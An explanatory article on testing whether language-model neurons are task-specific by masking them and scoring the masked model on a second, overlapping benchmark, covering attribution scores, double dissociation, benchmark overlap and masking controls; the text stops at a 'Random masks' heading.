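# Testing whether neurons are task-specific by masking them on a second, overlapping benchmark

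## What a second benchmark adds to a masking test

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. For large language models, one common method is the masking test. Researchers pick out a small set of the model's internal units, called neurons, that seem to matter for some task, switch them off, and see whether the model can still do the task. If it can't, the task depended on those neurons. Researchers need a second benchmark to test whether the neurons are specific to that task and can fairly be called, say, "maths neurons" or "law neurons".

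In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) switched off the 0.5% of units in Qwen3-8B that seemed most important for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. That was about 5,500 units, counting those in the model's attention parts as well as ordinary neurons. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.14% to 0.76%, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left it at 74.91%. This difference doesn't by itself show that the selected units are specific to maths. The team had also selected units in the same way for six other tasks, covering law, medicine, physical common sense and translation. When they tested each masked version of the model on all the tasks, nearly every score dropped close to zero.

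The same procedure reduced another model's GSM8K score, that of Gemma-3-12B-it, from 85.90% to 0.08%, while the random mask reduced it to 77.18%. The maths results alone don't distinguish the two models, but in Gemma, masking one task's units left performance on the other tasks mostly intact.

### Neurons, masks and attribution scores

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each input token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat this vector as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each part of a layer reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds the result back. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. The second part, the feed-forward or MLP block, contains the neurons and processes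 one token at a time.

A neuron here is one intermediate unit of the feed-forward block. In the simplest version it does this:

$$a_i = f(k_i \cdot h), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each neuron reads the vector $h$ from the stream. Neuron $i$ takes the dot product of $h$ with its fixed weights $k_i$ and applies a non-linear function $f$ to get a single number, the activation $a_i$. This activation scales a second fixed vector, $v_i$. The block then adds up the scaled vectors from all its neurons and writes the sum to the stream. Newer models also multiply $a_i$ by a second number, a gate, before the sum, but the structure is otherwise the same. The models that Li and Subramani study each have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

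Masking a neuron means replacing its activation $a_i$ with another value, most often zero. Setting it to zero removes the term $a_i v_i$ from the sum, so every later layer receives a stream without it. The weights don't change. Some researchers instead use the neuron's average activation or its activation on a different input. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used activations from a slightly altered version of the same problem and got similar results with zeros and averages.

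To decide which neurons to mask, one could in principle mask each in turn and watch the answer change. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and hundreds of examples this costs too much, so researchers compute an attribution score, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the model's answer. The version that Onami and colleagues use is short:

$$A_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial a_i}$$

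$P$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The derivative measures how fast that probability changes with the activation, and multiplying it by $a_i$ estimates how much the probability would fall if the activation were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. A neuron with activation 2 and slope 0.03 gets a score of 0.06, meaning that zeroing it should lower the probability of the correct answer by about six percentage points. This estimate can be wrong because the slope may change along the way, and because the score treats each neuron singly while the mask removes thousands together. Han and colleagues follow their scores with masking for much the same reason, which is that attribution approximates a neuron's causal role without testing it.

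The formula also has no term for any other task. Suppose a neuron helps the model keep to the answer format or write English. It raises the probability of the right answer on maths problems, so it gets a high maths score, but it would get a high law score too.

### Where the procedure comes from

Onami and colleagues trace the method of scoring neurons, masking the top $k$ and measuring the effect to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). In that paper, Dai, Dong and colleagues gave BERT, an early language model, fill-in-the-blank facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the neurons behind each one, a much narrower target than mathematical ability. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its real value in 20 steps and averaged the slopes along the way, which is a more careful version of the score above. They also wrote each fact in several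 wordings and kept only neurons that scored high across most of them, to drop the ones tied to a particular phrasing.

About four neurons per fact remained. Setting them to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. To check for collateral damage, Dai and colleagues also erased the 20 most frequent neurons for each of four kinds of fact and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the right words less probability. Erasing the place-of-birth neurons raised perplexity by 107% on places of birth and by 1% on other relations. For work location, the figures were 141% and 10%. The method therefore included a second target almost from the start, although knowledge of birthplaces is much narrower than the ability to solve word problems.

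In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) studied whole tasks rather than facts. They defined a task-specific neuron as one with a large effect on one task and a minimal effect on others, so their definition requires testing more than one task. By that standard, their results are mixed. Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 56.8% accuracy across eight tasks. Suppressing the neurons that their best method found for a task lowered average accuracy to 13.8% on that task and 26.8% on the others, while suppressing random neurons left both above 54%. The 30-point loss on other tasks is smaller than the 43-point loss on the target task, but it is hard to call minimal.

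Han and colleagues name the two roles that a task can play in such a comparison. The *source task* is the one researchers used to select the neurons, and the *target task* is the one on which they score the masked model. The loss of accuracy is an own-task drop when the two tasks are the same and a cross-task drop when they differ.

### Necessary, sufficient, specific

People who report a masking test may be making any of three claims about the neurons. The first is that they are necessary, meaning the model does worse without them. The second is that they are sufficient, meaning they could do the task with the rest of the network disabled. The third is that they are specific, meaning they matter more for this task than for others.

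Masking doesn't test whether the selected neurons are sufficient for a task, because it never runs them by themselves. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) do the opposite experiment. They run a selected subnetwork on the original problem while every other connection carries values from an altered problem with a different answer. They measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than running the altered problem.

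The random mask tests whether removing any 5,500 units from Qwen3-8B would break the model. That check is needed because a random mask alone cut Olmo-3-1025-7B's GSM8K score from 52.77% to 32.98%. But the random mask can't show that the 5,500 selected units are specific to maths, because the model may need them to produce any sensible answer at all. A random draw from about a million units will mostly hit ones that matter little for anything. The control therefore compares important units with ordinary ones, and general-purpose units would pass that comparison as easily as maths units would.

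Li and Subramani warn that a part of the model may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task, and they found this when masking large parts, namely attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. For most of their six tasks, masking the selected parts hurt performance more than masking a random set of the same size and mix of parts, so the selected parts were necessary. But masking a task's own parts reduced its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than masking parts selected for other tasks. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. Individual neurons were far more task-specific by this comparison, so the problem is not universal, but testing each set of parts only on its own task would not have revealed it.

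General damage is easiest to see in a model's raw output. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, zeroed the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of non-words. (Their units are the outputs of whole layers, not feed-forward neurons.) Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B then repeated the word "fool" over and over. With a random 1% of units zeroed instead, it completed the sentence as usual. The model that repeated "fool" would score zero on GSM8K, but that score would not show that the zeroed units were specific to maths.

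Some of the accuracies in Onami and colleagues' study may reflect a breakdown of this sort. PIQA, their test of physical common sense, offers two options per question. When they masked Qwen3-8B's PIQA units, accuracy fell from 78.78% to 0.0%. A model that had lost only its physical common sense could still get about half the questions right by guessing. A score of zero more likely means that the model had stopped giving answers that could be scored.

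This confusion is especially likely with maths word problems, which, as Kisako and colleagues point out, mix arithmetic with general text comprehension. To find out how many eggs Janet has left to sell, a model has to read a short story, keep track of the quantities, do the calculation and write out the answer. Neurons involved in any of these steps can score highly on GSM8K. *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with individual weights. When the weights to delete were chosen by their GSM8K ranking alone, five models lost reading comprehension and general knowledge as well as maths ability. Sparing the weights that also ranked high on a non-maths task reduced the damage outside maths to about the level caused by deleting weights at random.

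### The four cells

Testing whether neurons are task-specific requires at least two tasks and two masks. Task A might be GSM8K and task B might be ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Researchers select neurons on each task separately and mask each set in its own copy of the model. They then score both masked models on both tasks and subtract each score from the intact model's accuracy on the same task.

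| | Target task A | Target task B |
|---|---|---|
| **Mask from source task A** | own-task drop for A | cross-task drop: A's neurons, scored on B |
| **Mask from source task B** | cross-task drop: B's neurons, scored on A | own-task drop for B |

An ordinary masking test gives only the top left cell. In Qwen3-8B, all four drops are large. Gemma-3-12B-it comes close to the pattern that specialised neurons should produce, with large drops in the top left and bottom right cells and small drops in the other two.

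Both masks are needed because a difference along a single row or column of the table is ambiguous. Each row shows one mask's effect on both benchmarks, so a difference may only mean that one benchmark is easier to disrupt. Comparing the two masks within a column avoids that problem, but a difference there may only mean that one mask does more harm on every task. Damage in the off-diagonal cells does not rule out specialized neurons, because two benchmarks that rely on a common skill should share some damage even if every neuron in the model specializes in some skill.

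### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists used this table long before anyone masked a neuron, with brain lesions in place of masks. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, discusses a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If it spares the same ability by touch, the result is a single dissociation, which Teuber thought was weak evidence because sight might simply be more vulnerable. Better evidence would be a second lesion, somewhere else, that impairs touch and spares sight, which together with the first result would make a double dissociation. Shallice (1991), in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, lists differences in the resources that tasks demand among the artefacts that can mislead such inferences.

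The same artefact is easy to produce in a language model. Suppose a mask only lowers the chance of getting each reasoning step right, from 99% to 95%. Accuracy would fall by just four percentage points on one-step questions, but from about 90% to about 60% on ten-step maths problems. This would look like a maths deficit even if the mask contained no maths neurons.

Researchers now apply the stricter idea to networks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) requires that removing one part selectively impair one task and that removing another part selectively impair the other. Han and colleagues describe a case that meets this requirement. Masking a model's language neurons left its reasoning largely intact but caused grammatical errors, while masking its neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

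Teuber wrote that one needs a double dissociation for "conclusive proof" of specific function. Davies, like others before him, disagrees that the pattern is conclusive. Separate parts may be the best explanation of it, but it doesn't entail them. Teuber had also allowed that any sufficiently large lesion of the cortex might have both a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that perhaps depends on its size. A mask of several thousand neurons could easily have both effects.

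## Choosing the second benchmark and predicting the result

If neurons are specialised, how much masking one benchmark's neurons harms performance on another should depend on the skills the two benchmarks share. Suppose a model's neurons divide neatly by skill. Some handle reading, others arithmetic, others scientific facts, and a few select the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Masking the neurons this model uses for GSM8K would weaken its reading and its arithmetic. It would get plain sums wrong, and it would also do worse on a history quiz because it could no longer read the questions properly. Masking would therefore harm all three tasks even though each neuron handles only one skill.

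If a model instead had a single pool of general neurons that every task needs, masking its GSM8K neurons would damage the same three tasks. A second benchmark helps only if the mask would affect these two models differently, and for some pairs of benchmarks it wouldn't.

### Five ways two benchmarks can overlap

Some pairs are nearly the same task. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, has separate categories for simple calls in Python and in Java. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that scores on these categories correlate at 0.84 and concluded that they test one skill. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are a similar pair. With such pairs, all four drops should be large and roughly equal whether the neurons are specialised or general, so the test can't reveal specialisation. It can still expose a bad selection of neurons.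 If masking the Python neurons doesn't lower the Java score, those neurons probably reflect quirks of the sampled questions.

In other pairs, one task's skills include all of the other's. Plain sums such as 17 + 25 require arithmetic, and GSM8K requires arithmetic plus reading and planning. The sums mask should lower performance on both tasks, and so should the GSM8K mask if it is large enough to include the arithmetic neurons. All four drops are again large in both imaginary models. To tell the models apart, one can mask only GSM8K's task-only neurons, meaning those selected for GSM8K but not for the sums. In the neatly divided model, this would lower performance on GSM8K but not on the sums. The best possible result is a single dissociation, because the sums require no skill that GSM8K doesn't also require, so no mask can lower performance on the sums alone.

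GSM8K and ARC overlap partially. Both need reading and some reasoning, but only GSM8K needs much arithmetic, and only ARC needs many scientific facts. If the neurons are specialised, each mask should do some damage on the other task, but each benchmark's score should drop more under its own mask than under the other's, a pattern called a crossover. If the neurons are general, either mask should lower a benchmark's score about equally. The two predictions differ only in the size of the gap between the masks' effects, so predicting "some damage" fits both.

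Two tasks can also share an answer format but almost no skill. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) includes sets of four-option questions created to test factual knowledge, such as "What is the capital city of Australia?", and spatial reasoning, such as "Which shape is directly below the circle?" If neurons are specialised, masking those found for one of these tasks should only slightly lower accuracy on the other. But both tasks require the model to turn its answer into a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes attention heads in Chinchilla, a large language model, that directly raise the score of the correct letter. Masking components like these would push accuracy on both tasks towards 25%, even if the model's knowledge of geography and spatial reasoning were intact. Asking the same questions without the options would help to identify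 this problem, since a drop caused only by damage to letter selection should then disappear.

Finally, two tasks can share a skill but differ in format. For example, 17 + 25 can be posed as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python. If the neurons specialise in arithmetic, masking those found on one version should cause a *large* drop on the others. A small drop would suggest that the neurons are tied to the format of the question. Masking general-purpose neurons should also cause a large drop, so this kind of pair needs an additional task without arithmetic to distinguish the two explanations.

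### Easy tests and hard tests

Suppose the GSM8K neurons serve one of three functions: arithmetic, any step-by-step reasoning, or producing sensible text. If the model still translates well with these neurons masked, that rules out only the third function, because translating a sentence requires little arithmetic or step-by-step reasoning. ARC is a stricter test because masking neurons for general reasoning would probably lower the model's score. If the score doesn't drop, the case that these are arithmetic neurons is much stronger.

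A large drop in performance after masking is strong evidence against maths-specific neurons if the second benchmark tests translation, but hardly any evidence if it is another set of maths problems.

Han and colleagues tested whether neurons are specific to broad domains. They predicted that a task's neurons would matter for other tasks in the same domain but not for tasks in other domains. Masking the top 0.1% of neurons for a language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. This is good evidence for language neurons, but not for neurons specific to one language task, because performance on the other language tasks also fell.

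### Writing the prediction down

Without a prediction made beforehand, researchers can explain almost any result on the second benchmark. They can attribute a drop in accuracy to skills the tasks share, or the lack of a drop to task-specific neurons. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a mild example, using features extracted from a model's activations instead of neurons. Removing the components for facts about countries slightly lowered accuracy on translation, and the paper suggests that some country information and language information may overlap. This is plausible, but unchanged accuracy would have counted as evidence of specificity, so the drop supports the explanation only if someone predicted the overlap beforehand.

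*Reproducibility* (2025) calls explanations of this kind postdictions, and notes that AI research venues don't require authors to register predictions before running an experiment. Some researchers do it anyway. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, the researchers committed every metric, threshold and predicted direction to version control before the relevant data existed or anyone had read it. They released the version history with their code so that readers can check the order of events. They later marked each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never counted an unscoreable one as a pass or a failure. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated explanations of neurons, one rule required a disagreement of at least 0.25 between two sets, with a p-value below 0.05. The recorded outcome was "not shown".

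For GSM8K and a trivia quiz, the prediction might be that the GSM8K mask lowers the quiz score by at most five percentage points more than a matched random mask does, while the quiz's own mask lowers it by at least 20. A matched random mask covers the same number of neurons in each layer, chosen at random. The prediction would fail if the GSM8K mask lowered the quiz score by 15 points more than the random mask did. If the random mask sharply lowered the quiz score, the comparison could not be scored. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents a failed claim from being quietly replaced by a weaker one. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the same reason for setting numerical bars before analysis.

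### Estimating overlap without masking

A prediction also needs an estimate of task overlap that doesn't come from the neurons being tested. Otherwise the argument is circular, because we would infer the overlap from the shared neurons and then use it to explain why they are shared.

Benchmark names are a poor guide to whether two benchmarks overlap. One alternative is to test many models and see whether the same ones do well on both. Sha and Zhao found a rank correlation of 0.96 across 4,576 models between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 14 subjects. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that model rankings often agreed as closely between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as between two benchmarks of the same kind.

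These correlations probably overstate how many skills two tasks share, since a stronger model tends to be better at everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. The correlation also depends on which models are included, even when the questions stay the same. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. Even a stable correlation across models is weak evidence about which neurons any one model uses for the two tasks.

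A more direct approach is to look at the questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote rubrics that score a question from 0 to 5 or above on each of 18 kinds of demand, including quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of the natural sciences. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

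To predict a masking result, one could score both benchmarks this way and look for demands that are high in both. The profile describes what a question seems to require, but a model may reach the answer in some other way. The profile is still probably the best available starting point because it involves no masking.

### Benchmark Profiling

Kim and colleagues tried to measure the demands inside the model instead. Drawing on theories of human intelligence, they defined ten abilities: analogical, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial, temporal and commonsense reasoning, recall from a passage, long-term knowledge, and understanding of relationships between people or things. They used another language model to generate 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

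The team then ranked the weights in the feed-forward blocks by their estimated importance for each ability and set the top 1.024% to zero. (These are individual weights, so one neuron can keep some of its weights and lose others.) They ran each of the ten damaged models on ten ordinary benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

$$\text{AIS} = \frac{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{masked accuracy}}{\text{intact accuracy} - \text{chance accuracy}}$$

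If a model falls from 75% to 70% on a four-option benchmark, where chance is 25%, the score is (75 − 70)/(75 − 25), or 0.10. The model has lost a tenth of its above-chance accuracy. A negative score means accuracy rose.

The main finding was that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different mixtures of abilities. CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open are both knowledge question-answering benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing the weights for inductive reasoning damaged CommonsenseQA more than removing those for any other ability, with a score of 0.064. On NQ-Open, the same removal did the least damage of the ten, with a score of 0.019, and removing the weights for spatial and temporal reasoning did the most. Someone who chose these two benchmarks as a closely related pair might therefore find a small cross-task drop more impressive than it is.

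But some of the scores are odd. On GSM8K, removing the weights for long-term knowledge had a larger impact (0.091) than removing those for quantitative reasoning (0.060). Perhaps grade-school maths depends on factual knowledge more than one would expect, or perhaps the "knowledge" weights include many general ones. Kim and colleagues don't report a random mask, which could help decide between these explanations. Also, the questions in all ten sets have four options, so weights that deal with this format could rank highly for every ability.

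The published numbers are also inconsistent. Removing the weights for passage recall lowered NQ-Open accuracy from 17.89% to 12.02%, which gives a score of 0.33 by the formula, but the full table of scores lists 0.088. The rankings may still be informative, but the exact values don't seem safe to use as thresholds.

The larger problem is that Benchmark Profiling relies on ablation, which means removing parts of a network. If the procedure tends to pick weights that many tasks use, it will make unrelated benchmarks appear to share abilities, and a masking test with the same fault will seem to confirm that overlap. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence if rubric scores supported the same conclusion.

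### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita studied one skill in three formats. They gave three Llama-3 base models the same additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions as symbolic expressions, word problems and Python code. The models produced every answer as a single token. For each operation and format, the researchers usually collected 200 problems that the model had solved, and used half to select neurons and half to test them.

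The researchers selected neurons separately for each format. They used a quick attribution score to shortlist 2,000 neurons per layer. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a different problem, measured the actual effect, and kept the top 200. In Llama-3-8B they looked only at layer 16 and above, close to where the answer becomes readable from the model's internal state. The overlap between formats was proportionally greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

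Replacing only the shared neurons' activations with averages quickly weakened the model's preference for the right answer in all three formats. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and averaging the other late-layer neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right answer. Multiplication and division required keeping more neurons.

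The researchers also took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from about 50 neurons per layer fixed more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying activations from random neurons fixed almost none.

These results fit the prediction for a shared skill in different formats and make it unlikely that the three formats use entirely separate arithmetic neurons. The copying result is less conclusive than it looks because the copied activations may already have contained the finished answer. By layer 19 of Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier could read off the answer more than half the time.

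The study also doesn't show that the neurons are specific to arithmetic. Every task involves arithmetic and every format ends in a number, so neurons that help write any number could produce the same results. A better control would be a task with a numerical answer that needs no calculation, such as giving the year of a historical event or copying a figure from a paragraph. If the same mask left those answers intact, the case for arithmetic neurons would be much stronger.

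### What makes a benchmark usable

Even a well-chosen pair of benchmarks is useful only if the intact model scores well above chance on both. Otherwise, lucky guesses can distort the selection of neurons, as *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) warns about multiple-choice answers. The score also needs room to fall. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets only 4.7% on NQ-Open in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a mask could lower its score by at most 4.7 points, and a small drop would not show whether the masked neurons are task-specific.

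The number of questions sets the smallest effect that anyone can detect. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

which is 4 percentage points for 100 questions and about 1.3 for 1,000. Scoring both masks on the same questions usually makes the comparison between them more precise. Even so, a gap as small as the 0.7-point average that Li and Subramani found for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks would be very hard to see on a single benchmark of either size.

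The two benchmarks should use the same answer format where possible, unless format is what is being tested. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that removing only the answer options from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, lowered the average accuracy of 11 models from 66% to 51%. Comparing multiple-choice science with open-ended maths therefore mixes a difference in subject with a difference in format. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

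The two benchmarks should also need answers of roughly similar length, because small errors add up over many steps. Zhou and colleagues point out that ten easy additions graded as one question are much harder to get right than a single addition, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

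## Selecting the neurons, masking them and setting controls

A difference between two masks' effects is evidence of specialisation only if the masks are alike except for the task used to select their neurons. If the ARC mask is larger than the GSM8K mask, or takes more neurons from a layer that is sensitive to masking, it may reduce performance more on every benchmark for that reason alone.

### Scoring the neurons

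Gradient-times-activation, the score that Onami and colleagues use, approximates the effect of setting a neuron's activation to zero. Han and colleagues use attribution patching, which approximates a swap instead. The neuron takes the activation it would have on a slightly altered problem with a different answer:

$$A_i = (a_i^{\text{original}} - a_i^{\text{altered}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

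$L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one.

The earlier neuron with activation 2.0 and slope 0.03 had a gradient-times-activation score of 0.06. Suppose its activation is 2.0 on the problem 86 + 15 and 1.5 on the altered problem, 86 + 16. If the slope is the same for both kinds of score, attribution patching gives (2.0 − 1.5) × 0.03 = 0.015. Another neuron with the same slope might have an activation of 2.0 on both problems, perhaps because it keeps the model writing digits. Its gradient-times-activation score would also be 0.06, but its attribution patching score would be zero. Attribution patching can therefore exclude some general-purpose neurons before any masking.

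The choice of altered problem determines which neurons the scoring excludes. For ARC, Li and Subramani reorder the answer options so that a different letter is correct, as does *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). Both versions of a question require the same science, so neurons involved in recalling it may have similar activations on both and score close to zero, while neurons that track the position of the correct option score highly. Changing one number in a GSM8K story would similarly lower the ranking of many neurons involved in reading. The researcher may want to exclude these neurons, but doing so can make two benchmarks appear to share fewer neurons than they do.

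Both scores also rely on the slope at a single point, which can be misleadingly small. In a choice between two answers, the slope of the probability $P$ with respect to the difference in the answers' logits (raw scores) is $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.001 when it is 99.9% sure, so a crucial neuron can score 250 times lower on an easy question than on a hard one. Han and colleagues avoid this particular problem by measuring logits instead of the probability. A more general remedy is to average the slope over several points, as Dai and colleagues do. Li and Subramani use five points between the two inputs.

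Averaging helps more on some tasks than on others. Mueller and colleagues measured how far a selected subnetwork's behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is the best score and random selection scores about 0.75. For one family of methods in Llama-3.1 8B, averaging improved the score from 0.28 to 0.18 on arithmetic but only from 0.69 to 0.67 on ARC Easy. Because that is close to random selection, a small drop on ARC Easy after masking the neurons selected for it might only mean that the method had missed the important ones.

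The position of the score in the text matters too. Han and colleagues compute it at the last token before the answer, while Li and Subramani add it up over all tokens. The sum gives more weight to neurons that read the question, so it should probably produce more overlap between tasks that share reading. (Another option is to project each neuron's output directly onto the model's vocabulary.)

The score used to select neurons should match the way they are masked. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the effect of swapping one activation for another depends on the difference between them, while the effect of removing an activation depends on the activation itself. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. For example, if several units carry the same signal, swapping any one of them could change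 the answer while removing any one of them changes nothing. In the experiments in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that did well when the test swapped activations did much worse when it zeroed them.

### From scores to a mask

Each question gives its own ranking of neurons, and researchers have to combine the rankings into one mask. One way is to take the union, which means masking every neuron that passes a threshold on any question. Suppose 100 neurons pass on each question, of which 60 pass on every question in the benchmark and 40 pass only on questions about the same topic. A GSM8K sample with five kinds of problem would give a mask of 60 + 5 × 40 = 260 neurons. An ARC sample with 50 topics would give 60 + 50 × 40 = 2,060. The ARC mask would be almost eight times as large, although the number of neurons that pass on each question is the same in both benchmarks.

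A mask can produce the damage that researchers are looking for just by being large. Han and colleagues varied the size of their masks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Masking the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points, slightly more than the 15.0 points lost on other tasks in the same domain when they masked only the top 0.05%.

The usual alternative is to average each neuron's score over all the questions and take a fixed top $k$. Onami and colleagues do this, partly because a fixed threshold may mean different things on different tasks. A fixed $k$ makes the masks equal in size, but averaging favours neurons that help a little on every question. A neuron that scores 0.06 on one question in 50 and zero on the rest averages 0.0012, so it would rank below a neuron that scores 0.002 every time. On a broad benchmark like ARC, the top $k$ may be mostly neurons for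 reading and answer format, with few for any particular piece of science.

As a compromise, Li and Subramani take the top 10% of neurons for each question and keep those that appear for at least half of the questions. At the median, only 3.9% of a question's selected neurons survived. A union over their 1,000 questions would probably have included a large part of the model. Their rule can give larger masks to benchmarks with similar questions, because more neurons recur across them, whereas a union has the opposite bias. Anyone using their rule should still cut the two masks to the same size.

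The masks should also match in how many neurons they take from each layer. Otherwise a difference in damage may reflect that some layers are more sensitive than others. The simplest way is to set a quota for each layer and fill it from each task's ranking, although some layers will then contribute neurons with low scores. It seems sensible to also run the test with a single ranking over the whole model and check that the conclusion doesn't change.

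### Selecting on some questions and testing on others

Researchers should select neurons on one set of questions and measure the damage on another. Some neurons rank highly only because of accidents in the sample, such as a recurring name or phrase. If the test reuses the selection questions, masking these neurons inflates the own-task drop. It doesn't inflate the cross-task drop in the same way, because the other benchmark's questions weren't used to select the neurons. Reusing questions therefore makes the neurons look more task-specific than they are.

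Li and Subramani select neurons on 1,000 questions and test on 200 others, enough to detect a collapse in performance but not a subtle difference. Researchers who also want to tune the mask size or the scoring method need a third set. Mueller and colleagues provide separate training, validation and test sets, and for one task their private test set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data. This is a stricter test than a random split, which can put the same templates in both parts.

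### What to put in place of the activation

Zero may be a value that a neuron almost never takes, even though it seems the natural choice for switching the neuron off. Suppose a neuron's activation stays close to 3 on all text. It carries almost no information about the question, but the later layers were trained with its constant contribution present. Setting it to zero shifts the residual stream on every token, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

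Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion, where the information that the unit carried is lost, and spoofing, where the replacement value inserts false or inconsistent information. They searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the output of each attention head and feed-forward block of GPT-2-small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage beyond that minimum must be spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the component's average output and 11.1% as much as zero, so by this measure almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing.

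Researchers mostly choose among four replacement values:

| Replacement | Activation the neuron receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | may be far from the neuron's normal values |
| Mean | its average over some reference text | leaves its constant contribution in place |
| Resampled | its value on an unrelated input | inserts information about the wrong text |
| Counterfactual | its value on an altered version of the same problem | pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer |

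As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads, zeroing removes both a unit's average output and its variation around that average, while mean replacement removes only the variation. The effect of mean replacement therefore depends on which text is used to compute the average. For example, a neuron might have activation 3 on every maths problem and 0 on everything else. If the average comes from GSM8K, mean replacement changes nothing on GSM8K, even if the model relies on the neuron to recognise maths. Inserting the same value of 3 into an ARC question would falsely signal that the question is about maths. Averaging over mixed text would mostly avoid both problems.

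The choice of replacement value can greatly affect the raw damage. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.05% to 51.30% with the best replacement, each neuron's most common value. It was 49.71% with averages, 48.03% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with activations taken from random or machine-generated text.

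Setting neurons to zero and setting them to their average activation often give similar results when those averages are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on grammar tasks. The resulting performance drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models whose average activations were near zero, but at 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often further from zero. The random control also mattered, because replacing the selected units with their averages reduced performance by 7.88% on average, and doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%.

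The comparison between tasks seems more stable across masking methods than the raw drops. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Han and colleagues found that masking neurons for formal reasoning, such as maths and logic, lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points with counterfactual values, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. These drops were 12, 13 and 9 times as large as the drops in other domains. Raw drops are therefore not comparable between studies that use different masking methods, but all three methods support the same conclusion about formal reasoning. For a pair like GSM8K and ARC, where good counterfactual versions are hard to write, it is probably best to run the test with both zeros and averages.

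### Random masks

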